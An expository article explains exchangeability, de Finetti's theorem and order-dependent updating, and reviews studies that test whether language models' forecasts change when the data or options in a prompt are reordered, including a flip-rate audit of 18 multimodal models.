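# Exchangeability and order invariance in language-model predictions

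## Exchangeability and the assumptions behind statistical samples

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its joint probability stays the same however its values are reordered. People often make this assumption in everyday statistics, usually without naming it, when they treat a list of results as a sample. Large language models predict text one piece at a time and receive a list of results as text in one particular order, so researchers need to test each model to find out whether its predictions satisfy the assumption.

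*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a hypothetical trial in which a drug company tests a new headache treatment against ibuprofen on 100 patients and records whether each one is free of symptoms four hours later. After fifty outcomes, the company asks a language model about the remaining patients. Suppose an analyst gives the model the fifty outcomes and gets a forecast for patient 51, then gives it the same outcomes in another order and gets a different forecast. By the design of the trial, the order of the patients carries no information, so the analyst has no reason to prefer either forecast.

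The trial is a thought experiment, but reordering also changes real models' probabilities. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) put eight worked examples before each of 1,200 multiple-choice questions and ran each question with the examples in sixteen random orders. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the probability of the correct answer had an average standard deviation of 0.0158 across the orders, or about 1.6 percentage points. That was usually too little to change which answer ranked first, but a forecaster who ignored order would give the same probability every time.

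### Random samples and exchangeable sequences

In the textbook sense, a random sample is a set of observations that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every observation comes from the same distribution, and once that distribution is known, no observation gives information about another. For example, if each patient recovers independently with probability p, a particular sequence of n outcomes with h recoveries has probability pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The order of the patients doesn't affect this probability, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

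The condition "once one knows that distribution" matters because in a trial nobody knows p. If the analyst treated the outcomes as independent, with no unknown rate behind them, the probability of the next outcome would be the same whatever the earlier outcomes were, as Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in their review *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*. The first fifty patients would have no bearing on the fifty-first, and there would be no point in running the trial. Anyone who hopes to learn the rate has to treat the outcomes as dependent, meaning that each is evidence about the others, even though no patient's headache affects anyone else's.

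Exchangeability drops the independence and keeps the indifference to order. Write p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) for the joint probability of the values x₁ to xₙ in that order. The sequence is exchangeable if

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x_σ(1), x_σ(2), …, x_σ(n))

for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, and an infinite sequence is exchangeable if this holds for every n. Where an observation has several parts, the parts travel together: in the headache trial, a patient's outcome moves along with the record of which drug the patient took. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but plenty of exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. Whether a particular set of data deserves the assumption is a separate judgement, about how the data arose.

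### Pólya's urn

The standard example of a sequence that is exchangeable but not independent is an urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour.

Three sequences of three draws contain exactly two reds, and their probabilities work out as follows.

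| Sequence | First draw | Second draw | Third draw | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| red, blue, red | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |
| blue, red, red | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |

The products agree because reordering the colours only changes which numerator goes with which denominator. The urn holds two balls at the first draw, three at the second and four at the third, whatever colours have been drawn, so the denominators are always 2, 3 and 4. The first red drawn always contributes a numerator of 1, the second red a 2, and the single blue a 1. The same argument works for any number of draws.

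The draws are nevertheless dependent, because each one changes the odds for those that follow. Before any ball is drawn, every draw has the same 1/2 chance of being red. Once the first ball is drawn, the chance that the second is red rises to 2/3 if the first was red and falls to 1/3 if it was blue.

### De Finetti's theorem

The urn looks like a process in which the past physically changes the future. There is another way to produce exactly the same probabilities, with no added balls, and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that something similar holds for every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. In the form that Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) give in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, the theorem states that for any such sequence there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 for which

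P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p)

holds for every n, where h is the number of ones among x₁ to xₙ. The expression inside the integral is the i.i.d. probability from before. The integral averages it over possible values of p, with weights that μ supplies. One can therefore imagine the sequence arising in two steps: pick a rate p once, at random from μ, and then make every draw independently at that rate.

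For Pólya's urn with one ball of each colour, μ is uniform, so all rates are equally likely. The integral of p²(1 − p) from 0 to 1 is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which matches the probability of each of the three sequences above. An observer who saw only the colours could not tell the urn from a coin with an unknown bias chosen uniformly at random.

The theorem allows someone who judges that order does not matter in a sequence of any length to reason as if there were a fixed but unknown rate. They can hold a prior distribution over that rate and update it by Bayes' rule as results come in. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, take this to mean that the rate need not exist as a physical property. On their reading, a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success is expressing exchangeable beliefs about patients, which the evidence so far has concentrated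 near 0.6. In discussion of the piece, Herrmann added that the theorem does not rule out real chances, and only shows that ordinary statistical reasoning can do without them.

The theorem does not require μ to be reasonable, so a person with exchangeable beliefs can start from an absurd prior. Exchangeability offers some protection in the long run, since Fortini and Petrone show that the forecasts and observed frequencies in an exchangeable sequence converge to the same limit with probability one. But that probability is the forecaster's own, so the result does not help a forecaster whose μ gives no weight to rates near the true one.

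### Why only the counts matter

To get an actual forecast one has to choose μ. The usual choice for zeros and ones is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ for two positive numbers a and b. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the data, pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The product has the same shape as before, with a + h in place of a and b + n − h in place of b. Its mean is the probability that the next observation is a one, or, for a coin, heads:

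P(next is heads) = (heads + a) / (n + a + b)

This is the Beta-Bernoulli rule. Here a and b act like counts of imaginary heads and tails seen before the data. With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform and the rule becomes (heads + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the proportion of red balls in Pólya's urn after n draws if each red draw counts as heads.

The only data in the formula are the number of heads and the number of flips. Suppose thirty of the fifty patients recovered. An analyst who sets a = b = 1 would forecast a 31/52 chance, or about 0.60, that the next patient recovers. Thirty recoveries can be arranged among fifty patients in roughly 47 trillion ways, and the forecast is the same for all of them. An analyst with a stronger prior belief in an even split, such as a = b = 10, would get 40/70, or about 0.57. The two analysts can reasonably disagree, but neither has a good reason to change the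 forecast when the patient records are reordered.

The exact formula depends on the Beta prior. Fortini and Petrone cite Diaconis and Ylvisaker's result that, for such data, no other prior makes the forecast a straight-line function of the observed average at every sample size. But under any prior, and for observations with any finite number of possible values, the forecast from an exchangeable sequence depends on the past only through how often each value has occurred.

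Forecasts depend on the order of the data if the forecasting rule gives older observations less weight. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts of several small open models with a modified Beta-Bernoulli rule, which keeps running totals for heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. The ordinary rule has γ = 1, and a γ below 1 makes older flips count for less. A value slightly below 1 described the models better than the ordinary rule did, and in some cases matched them almost perfectly. As an illustration with a much stronger discount, suppose γ = 0.9 and both totals start at 1. The forecast probability of recovery is then about 0.12 if the thirty recoveries come before the twenty failures, and about 0.96 if they come after.

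Gupta and colleagues tested this on sequences in which the chance of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Recent flips were more informative in these sequences, so a forecaster should give them more weight. In the headache trial, giving recent results more weight would be a mistake.

A model can also miss the Beta-Bernoulli rule without being sensitive to order. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 coin flips to seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and compared each forecast with (heads + 1)/(n + 2). Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. Neither error by itself shows that order affected the forecasts. A forecaster with a = b = 1,000 would also stay near one half, whatever the order of the flips.

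### Finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem requires an exchangeable sequence that can be extended indefinitely. If an urn holds one red and one blue ball and both are drawn without replacement, the outcome is red-blue or blue-red, each with probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. But no mixture of i.i.d. sequences can produce it. Let p be the probability of red and μ the mixing distribution over p. Two reds have probability zero, so the average of p² under μ must be zero, which forces p to be 0 with certainty. Two blues also have probability zero, which likewise forces p to be 1 with certainty, a contradiction.

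An unknown rate cannot explain draws made without replacement, because the dependence runs in the opposite direction. When an unknown rate lies behind a sequence, a red is evidence for a higher rate, so it can only make further reds more likely or leave their probability unchanged. Without replacement, a red makes further reds less likely because fewer remain. If two such draws must differ in colour, they cannot even be the start of an exchangeable sequence of three, because every two of the three draws would have to differ and there are only two colours.

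The trouble mostly goes away with a large urn, because removing a few balls hardly changes what is left. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) gives a bound for the first k observations of an exchangeable sequence of length n, where each observation has c possible values. Their joint distribution is within 2ck/n of some mixture of i.i.d. sequences, where distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For zeros and ones, c is 2, so the largest gap is at most 2k/n. For fifty patients out of a population of 10,000, the gap is at most 0.01. For fifty out of 100, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. An analyst who wants to speak of an unknown recovery rate in the headache trial should therefore treat its patients as the start of a much longer sequence of possible patients. This fits the usual aim of a trial,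 which is to inform the treatment of people outside it.

### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the text that the user supplies, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are enough to extract a forecast. If an outcome takes up several tokens, one multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Gupta and colleagues had to do this with coin flips because some models split "tails" into two tokens. They then rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to one. The result is the model's predictive distribution, the probabilities it gives to the next observation after those in the prompt.

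To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text, and repeats. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used in each draw. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values favour the likelier tokens, and close to 0 the likeliest token is nearly always drawn. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40, a temperature of 0.7 turns them into roughly 0.64 and 0.36. Estimating the forecast by counting answers sampled at that temperature would therefore give about 0.64 instead of 0.60, and collecting more answers would not correct the error. Samanta and colleagues generated their models' conversation turns at temperature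 0.7 but read the forecasts directly from the token probabilities, so the setting did not distort them.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations. When the analyst pastes fifty outcomes into the prompt, the weights don't change, and the model predicts from those examples alone. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Multiplying next-token probabilities along a whole sequence gives the joint probability of that sequence. A language model thus has a joint distribution over lists of patient outcomes, but multiplying the probabilities does not guarantee that this distribution is exchangeable. According to Fortini and Petrone, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when, at every point, the forecast for the next observation does not depend on the order of the past ones and the next two observations are equally likely in either order.

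Order invariance is the requirement on past observations, that the predictive distribution be the same whatever the order in which the same data appear. It does not suffice for exchangeability. For example, a forecaster might give red a probability of 0.5 on the first draw, 0.9 after a single red and 0.5 after a single blue, and then base all later predictions only on the counts. Reordering the past never changes this forecaster's predictions. But red-then-blue has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and blue-then-red has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while exchangeability requires the two to be equal. Shuffling the prompt could not reveal this failure, but a test that has the model continue the data, such as a check of the martingale property, can look for failures of this kind.

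Whether a model's predictions are exchangeable matters because de Finetti's theorem connects next-token prediction to Bayesian inference. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses the theorem to argue that learning to predict the next item of an exchangeable sequence amounts to inferring the hidden process that generated the items. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, "in-context exchangeable" if its joint distribution is exchangeable, and notes that the theorem applies to the model only in that case. Otherwise, the model's "prior" about the recovery rate has no exact meaning, although the term may still be a useful approximation.

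### Order invariance and independent answers

Two different properties go by the loose description that a model "treats the data as i.i.d.", and people often confuse them.

To test order invariance, one reorders the observations in the prompt and compares the resulting predictive distributions. This requires no random sampling from the model if its token probabilities are available. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports a test of this kind on models that predict what participants in psychology experiments will choose. For each prediction, the test put the participant's earlier trials into 50 random orders and measured how much the response probabilities varied. On a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, and where the order of earlier trials carries no information, models fine-tuned on such data were nearly invariant, with a variance near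 zero.

Independence concerns whether many answers to the same prompt are separate draws from one distribution or whether some carry information about others. This depends largely on how one collects the answers. In separate calls, each request contains the same prompt and none of the other answers. In one-context sampling, the model gives its answers one after another in a single response or conversation, so each becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Samanta and colleagues made a related comparison, presenting the same coin flips either in a fresh prompt each time or in a running conversation that kept the model's earlier replies. The smaller models could give visibly different forecasts in the two formats.

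A model's answers can be i.i.d. without its forecasts being order invariant, and the reverse is also possible. Even if a model's forecast depends heavily on the order of the fifty patients, its answers are i.i.d. when the analyst fixes one order and makes separate calls, provided the software does draw afresh each time from the same probabilities. A model that follows the Pólya urn exactly is exchangeable, so its forecasts are order invariant. If it is asked for one colour in each of three separate calls, with no data in the prompt, each answer is red with probability 1/2 regardless of the others, so all three agree with probability 1/4. If it is asked for three colours within one context, they agree with probability 1/2, because the model treats its earlier answers as evidence about the next. Any forecaster that learns from data will produce dependent answers if it treats its own output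 as data.

These problems need different remedies. Averaging forecasts over many orders of the patients does not address dependence among answers that share a context. Making a thousand separate calls with the patients in one order gives a very precise estimate of the model's forecast for that order, but no information about its forecast for a different order.

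## When the order of evidence should not matter, and when it should

Suppose one detective finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and then hears testimony about her alibi, while another hears about the alibi first. Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* uses this case to illustrate the widely accepted principle that detectives who end up with the same information should reach the same opinion about the maid. This principle doesn't apply directly to a language model whose prompt has been shuffled, because shuffling data is different from learning the same facts in a different order. The model can therefore change its forecast after the shuffle without breaking a law of probability.

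### Conditioning commutes

To condition on evidence A is to replace the probability of each hypothesis H with P(H | A), which equals P(H and A) / P(A). If B arrives afterwards, conditioning again gives

P(H and A and B) / P(A and B)

because the factor P(A) from the first step cancels. "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so learning B first gives the same result. Conditioning therefore commutes, and this is a theorem that holds for every probability distribution, however strange.

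Suppose a predictor for coin tosses gives the first toss an even chance of heads and each later toss a probability of 0.9 of matching the one before. Its user learns that toss 1 was heads and toss 3 was tails, and wants to know about toss 2. Learning about toss 1 first raises the probability that toss 2 was heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and learning about toss 3 then returns it to 0.5. If the user learns about toss 3 first, the probability falls to 0.1 and then rises to 0.5. The order changes the intermediate probability but not the final one.

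### Reordering the data changes the event

Exchangeability requires two different events, "first heads, then tails" and "first tails, then heads", to be equally probable. The matching predictor fails this requirement badly, as its probabilities for the six sequences with two heads and two tails show.

| Sequence | Calculation | Probability | Forecast of heads on toss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHTT | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.1 |
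| TTHH | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.9 |
| HTTH | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.9 |
| THHT | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.1 |
| HTHT | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| THTH | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9 |

An exchangeable distribution would give all six sequences the same probability, but this one makes HHTT 81 times as probable as HTHT. Even so, every forecast in the last column comes from correct conditioning. HHTT and TTHH are different events, and no theorem requires them to lead to the same forecast for toss 5. The belief that they should is a judgement about coins, and it would be wrong for a process in which outcomes tend to persist, such as daily weather.

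The same holds for a prompt. When the analyst in the headache trial moves patient 40 to the top of the list, the model conditions on a different string of tokens. This is true even if every record carries a label, as in "Patient 12 recovered. Patient 7 did not." Swapping the two sentences leaves the facts about the patients unchanged, but it changes which patient the writer mentioned first, and the model conditions on that too. The commutativity of conditioning therefore doesn't guarantee the same forecast without the further premise that the order of mention has no bearing on anyone's recovery. That premise is true in a well-run trial, but the support for it comes from how the trial works.

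### Is an order-sensitive model incoherent?

Falck and colleagues call a model's predictions incoherent if they depend on the order of exchangeable patients. Coherence has a narrower meaning in probability theory, where a set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the axioms. This ensures that no set of bets at those odds is certain to lose money.

Any next-token model meets that standard as a distribution over strings. At each step its probabilities are non-negative and add up to one, so the products along all strings of a given length also add up to one. For example, the matching predictor's probabilities for the sixteen possible sequences of four tosses add up to one, and all its forecasts follow from them. If it predicts a fair coin badly, that is because it lacks a symmetry the task requires.

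This defence is correct, but it doesn't help the drug company much. Suppose the model gives patient 51 a 0.55 chance of recovery under one order of the records and 0.65 under another. The company knows that the order means nothing, so it has two forecasts from the same evidence and no reason to prefer either. If it used each forecast as its price for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient recovers, a rival could buy a ticket at 55 cents, sell it back at 65 cents and keep the difference whatever happened to the patient. The company's prices are therefore incoherent, even though the model's probabilities for strings are coherent. The incoherence comes from combining an order-sensitive model with a user who knows that order is irrelevant.

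The company could protect itself from the rival by fixing the order in advance, for example alphabetically by surname. Its prices would then be consistent, but the forecast would still depend on the patients' surnames. The harm depends on how much the order changes the forecasts and how accurate they are. Chlon and colleagues similarly argue that violations of exchangeability are "not binary refutations" of a Bayesian account of these models, and propose measuring the damage as a loss of predictive accuracy.

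A model may also lack the information that makes the data exchangeable. In a comment on the essay by Herrmann and colleagues, a reader pointed out that exchangeability always depends on background knowledge. People have exchangeable beliefs about coin flips, but they might not if they didn't know the results came from coin flips, or if they knew the initial conditions of each flip. If a prompt lists fifty results without their source, they could be in random order, ordered by date, or sorted in some other way.

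A sensible forecaster who is unsure how the data arose will respond to order to some extent. Suppose the forecaster assigns probability 0.8 to a coin with a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and 0.2 to the matching process. Under the first hypothesis, each of the six sequences in the table has probability 1/30. After HHTT, the probability of the matching process rises to about 0.23, and the forecast of heads is about 0.41. After TTHH the forecast is about 0.59, and after HTHT it is very close to 0.5, because that sequence nearly rules out the matching process. This forecaster updates correctly throughout. If the forecaster then learns that the results are in random order, the matching hypothesis is ruled out and all the forecasts should return to 0.5. A fair test of whether a model ignores irrelevant order should therefore either state how the data arose or use data for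 which this is obvious.

### Uncertain evidence

So far the evidence has been certain. Suppose instead that someone glances at a jellybean in dim light, and the glance raises their probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8. They have not learned for certain that it is red, so they cannot condition on that. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for passing such a change on to other beliefs:

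q(A) = p(A | E₁)q(E₁) + … + p(A | Eₙ)q(Eₙ)

Here p is the old probability, q is the new one, and exactly one of the possibilities E₁ to Eₙ is true. The experience fixes the new probabilities of the E's, and the rule leaves every probability conditional on any one of them unchanged. If the person thinks a red jellybean has a 0.7 chance of being cherry-flavoured and one of any other colour has a 0.1 chance, the new probability of cherry is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

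Jeffrey conditioning can give different results depending on the order of the updates. If a person's first glance sets their probability of red to 0.8 and a second sets it to 0.9, they end at 0.9, but they would end at 0.8 if the updates were reversed. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes a similar example as one in which the second piece of evidence "overwrites" the first.

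Philosophers have disagreed about whether this is a defect. In the best-known defence, *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, Lange (2000) argues that swapping the numbers does not swap the experiences. The Bayes factor, which is the new odds divided by the old odds, makes this precise. The glance that takes the probability of red from 0.1 to 0.8 changes the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. The glance that takes it from 0.8 to 0.9 changes them from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. If the weaker glance comes first, it moves the odds to 1:4, and the stronger one then moves them to 9:1, so the final probability is 0.9 in either order. Swapping the numbers instead would require two different glances, the first with a factor of 81 and the second with a factor of 4/9, which would be evidence against red.

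In 1978, Hartry Field proposed using Bayes factors to represent what an experience contributes. Updates with fixed Bayes factors commute because multiplication does. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argued that the worry about order was unjustified because people had represented identical learning by identical final probabilities instead of identical Bayes factors. He also proved that, under mild conditions, updates commute only if their Bayes factors are the same in both orders. In a later note, *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, he traces the diagnosis to letters that Rudolf Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Carnap argued that a new probability reflects the old evidence as well as the new, so it cannot measure what the latest experience added.

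Fixed Bayes factors also have problems. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that if every look at the same jellybean multiplies the odds by the same amount, one could become nearly certain of its colour just by looking repeatedly. With a factor of 36, two looks would raise the probability from 0.1 to above 0.99. Wagner responds by keeping Field's mathematics but dropping Field's idea that a given physical stimulus always carries the same factor.

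Weisberg raises a harder problem, in which the person also notices that the lamps in the room are tinted red. Whether they notice this before or after looking at the jellybean, the look should count for little. But if looking first would have raised the probability of red from 0.1 to 0.9, then by Wagner's result the look must have the same factor of 81 for someone who already knows about the lamps. Learning about the lamps afterwards doesn't weaken the look's effect either, because Jeffrey's rule keeps probabilities conditional on the jellybean's colour fixed. If the lamps had no bearing on the colour before the look, they have none after it. Weisberg concludes that anyone who uses the rule must give up either commutativity or the principle that background beliefs can undercut the support that any experience provides.

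*Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019) argues that Lange's defence of Jeffrey conditioning does not work in general, because under it the rule either fails to commute its inputs or commutes inputs of the wrong kind. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues that Jeffrey conditioning can be recast as ordinary conditioning if the propositions one may condition on form a richer set than those whose probabilities one is updating. If that is right, any remaining dependence on order comes from conditioning on different propositions, as with the shuffled prompt.

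It helps prompt writers to distinguish a stated probability from a piece of evidence. If a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain and later revises this to 40%, the second figure already takes account of the first, so a reader who adopts it loses no information. Two independent witnesses, however, should each multiply the odds by a factor that reflects their reliability, and the order in which they speak should make no difference. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* notes that methods like this, which represent uncertain evidence by likelihoods, give the same result in any order. They also handle two contradictory reports better, because they give the pair probability zero, which alerts the user to an error in the model, while Jeffrey's rule can keep the later report without any warning.

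### Partial exchangeability

Some sequences have less symmetry than a list of trial patients but still have some structure. In the matching process, for example, the first toss and the number of transitions of each type determine a sequence's probability, while the number of heads alone does not. HHTHT and HTHHT both start with heads and contain one heads-to-heads transition, two heads-to-tails and one tails-to-heads, so each has probability 0.00045. HHHTT also has three heads and two tails, but its transitions are different and its probability is 0.03645.

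Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call a process partially exchangeable if any two sequences with the same starting state and the same transition counts are equally probable. They proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem, that a recurrent process (one that keeps returning to its starting state) is partially exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the past only through the current state. Someone who judges that only the starting state and transition counts matter can therefore reason as if there were a fixed but unknown set of transition probabilities.

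The recurrence condition is necessary. For example, suppose a light bulb works on the first day, fails at some point and never works again. Its starting state and transition counts determine the whole sequence, so partial exchangeability never requires two different sequences to have the same probability, and the process is partially exchangeable whatever the distribution of the bulb's lifetime. But a bulb that always fails on day 100 isn't a mixture of Markov chains, because in a Markov chain the chance of failing the next day is the same every day that the bulb still works.

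In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, ordinary exchangeability is the zero-order case of a family of such symmetries, the case in which not even the previous observation matters. Higher orders look back over more observations. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies transformers that must predict the next token of a Markov chain from the sequence so far, and derives the best possible predictor for this task. It counts how often each token has followed the current context and adds a small constant to every count. For a two-outcome chain that looks back one step, with an added constant of 1, the rule is

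P(next is heads | last was tails) = (tails-to-heads transitions + 1) / (all transitions from tails + 2)

In HHHHTTTT, none of the three transitions from tails is to heads, so the forecast probability of heads on the next flip is 1/5. In HTHTHTHT, all three transitions from tails are to heads, so the forecast is 4/5. The Beta-Bernoulli rule with a uniform prior gives 1/2 in both cases. If the data come from a Markov chain, a model that ignores their order discards the information it needs.

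### Order as information

A reordering is task-preserving if it leaves the correct answer and all relevant information unchanged. Many reorderings are not task-preserving. Weisberg observes that a driver who sees a traffic light look red and then green should draw a different conclusion about the junction from one who sees green and then red. Temperatures of 39.5, 38.6 and 37.4 degrees on three successive mornings suggest that a patient is recovering, while the same readings in reverse suggest that the patient is getting worse. In a chronology, the order of events limits what could have caused what. Chlon and colleagues call this kind of order semantic and test it separately from task-preserving order.

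Whether a reordering is task-preserving depends on the question as well as the data. If the headache trial's records are in order of enrolment, shuffling them should not affect an estimate of the overall recovery rate, but it would destroy the evidence of whether the clinic had changed its procedure halfway through. Within a single prompt, one can usually rearrange the worked examples that precede a question without changing the task, but not the words inside each example.

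Adaptive experiments, in which each trial depends on the participant's earlier responses, are a subtler case. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports testing 50 random orders for one such experiment and for the odd-one-out task. The study fine-tuned fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on choices from 160 psychological experiments.

The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly varied with trial order on the odd-one-out task, which had 768 participants. The experimenters chose the objects for each trial without regard to earlier answers and gave no feedback, so the trials were independent. The predictions did change with order on the adaptive task, in which 1,295 participants chose between rewards at different times. This task adjusted each offer based on the previous answer to find the point at which the person was indifferent. The study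 interprets this contrast as evidence that the models respect exchangeability where the design calls for it and use order where it is informative.

The odd-one-out result is what the design requires, but it would also appear if a model did not use the earlier trials. The study does show that models use earlier content in sequential experiments. When generic placeholders replaced the details of stimuli and feedback in 27 of these experiments, average performance fell below chance. The odd-one-out task could be checked by deleting the earlier trials and seeing whether the predictions get worse.

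The adaptive result is harder to interpret. Shuffling the trials produces a series of offers that the procedure could never have generated, so the full sequence of offers and answers is not exchangeable. But if each answer depends only on the current offer and a fixed level of patience, the probability of the answers given the offers is a product with one factor per trial, and the rule for choosing offers adds no information about the person's patience. An ideal forecaster who knew all this would make the same prediction from the pairs of offers and answers in any order. Order would carry extra information only if the participants changed during the session, for instance by getting tired or by comparing each offer with the last. The models' sensitivity to order could reflect such effects, but it could also come from giving the latest trials more weight, which would work well in the original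 order because later offers tend to lie closest to the point of indifference. Comparing prediction accuracy under the original and shuffled orders would show whether the order helped, but would not by itself separate these explanations.

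## Shuffling the prompt: how often answers change

The most direct way to test whether a model ignores irrelevant order is to shuffle the prompt and ask again. Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that the order of worked examples affects language models' answers, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka later reported the same for the order of options in multiple-choice questions. More recent tests also shuffle retrieved documents, images and experimental results. The more careful tests include a measurement of how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated in the same order.

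### Flips and chance

The tester reorders each question in several ways that don't change the task, runs the model on each version, and matches each answer letter to the option it stands for. Suppose the options are (A) aspirin, (B) ibuprofen and (C) paracetamol, and a reordered version lists them as (A) paracetamol, (B) aspirin and (C) ibuprofen. A model that answers B both times has switched from ibuprofen to aspirin, while one that answers B and then C has chosen ibuprofen twice. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option, regardless of its letter, changes at least once across a fixed number of runs.

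Some answers change without any reordering, because the software draws tokens at random. Even at temperature 0, a commercial service may not return the same answer every time. Suppose each run has a 3% chance of departing from the model's usual answer. The probability that six runs all give the usual answer is then 0.97⁶, or about 0.83, so about 17% of questions show a flip by chance alone. The figure is 9% for three runs and 46% for twenty. Flip rates based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, and a flip rate of 17% over six runs doesn't by itself show that order matters.

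A same-order control corrects for chance flips. The tester runs one unchanged prompt as many times as the shuffled prompts and subtracts its flip rate from theirs. The result is approximate, because some questions would flip for both reasons. If chance alone would flip 15% of questions and order alone would flip 20%, independently of each other, then 32% flip in the shuffled runs, and subtracting 15 points leaves 17% instead of 20%. The overlap is probably larger in practice, since either chance or order can easily flip a question on which the model is nearly undecided.

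Near-ties also make the flip rate a crude measure of order sensitivity. If reordering lowers the leading answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the most likely answer stays the same, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can change it. The flip rate misses most shifts as small as those Chlon and colleagues measured, and it can be zero even when the predictive distribution depends on order.

### The FACET-PROBE audit

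Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, applied this test to 18 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The models, all accessed in May 2026, were six commercial ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and twelve open ones with 0.8 to 38 billion parameters. The audit, called FACET-PROBE, covers 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials. For each question, the researchers drew six orders at random and gave the same six to every model, repeating some where fewer than six existed.

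The audit shuffled five kinds of material. The table gives the mean flip rate over all 18 models, then the rates for the most stable model, another leading commercial model and the smallest open model.

| What the audit reordered | All 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | ChatGPT 5.5 | Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images together | 50% | 25% | 24% | 84% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% | 23% | 72% |
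| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 9% | 79% |
| Ranked documents from a search | 26% | 8% | 26% | 41% |
| Sets of images | 24% | 10% | 15% | 35% |

Every model changed some of its answers when the order changed. The average rate of change over the five kinds ranged from 13.4% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 to 62% for Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B.

In one of the two image datasets, 52 of the 70 questions referred to an image's position, either in the question or in the answer options. Shuffling the images changes the meaning of such a question, so a model that changes its answer may well be right. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore excluded these questions from the image figures, along with 5 of the 200 in the other dataset.

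The 50% figure for mixed text and images is less certain than the others because many of the answers were whole paragraphs, and another language model had to judge whether two paragraphs gave the same answer. On a dataset with short answers, this judge found 5 to 11 percentage points more flips in the Gemini models' output than a direct comparison with the correct answer did. One would expect some gap, since the direct comparison misses a change from one wrong answer to another.

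More capable models flipped less often. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between estimated ability and flip rate was about −0.95. This overstates the independent evidence, because many of the models belong to the same few families and the ability estimates come from the same trials as the flip rates. Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. With mixed-media questions excluded, the flip rate fell from 57% to 29% as the Qwen models grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In the InternVL family, it fell only from 37% at 4 billion parameters to 32% at 14 billion, and was 33% at 38 billion.

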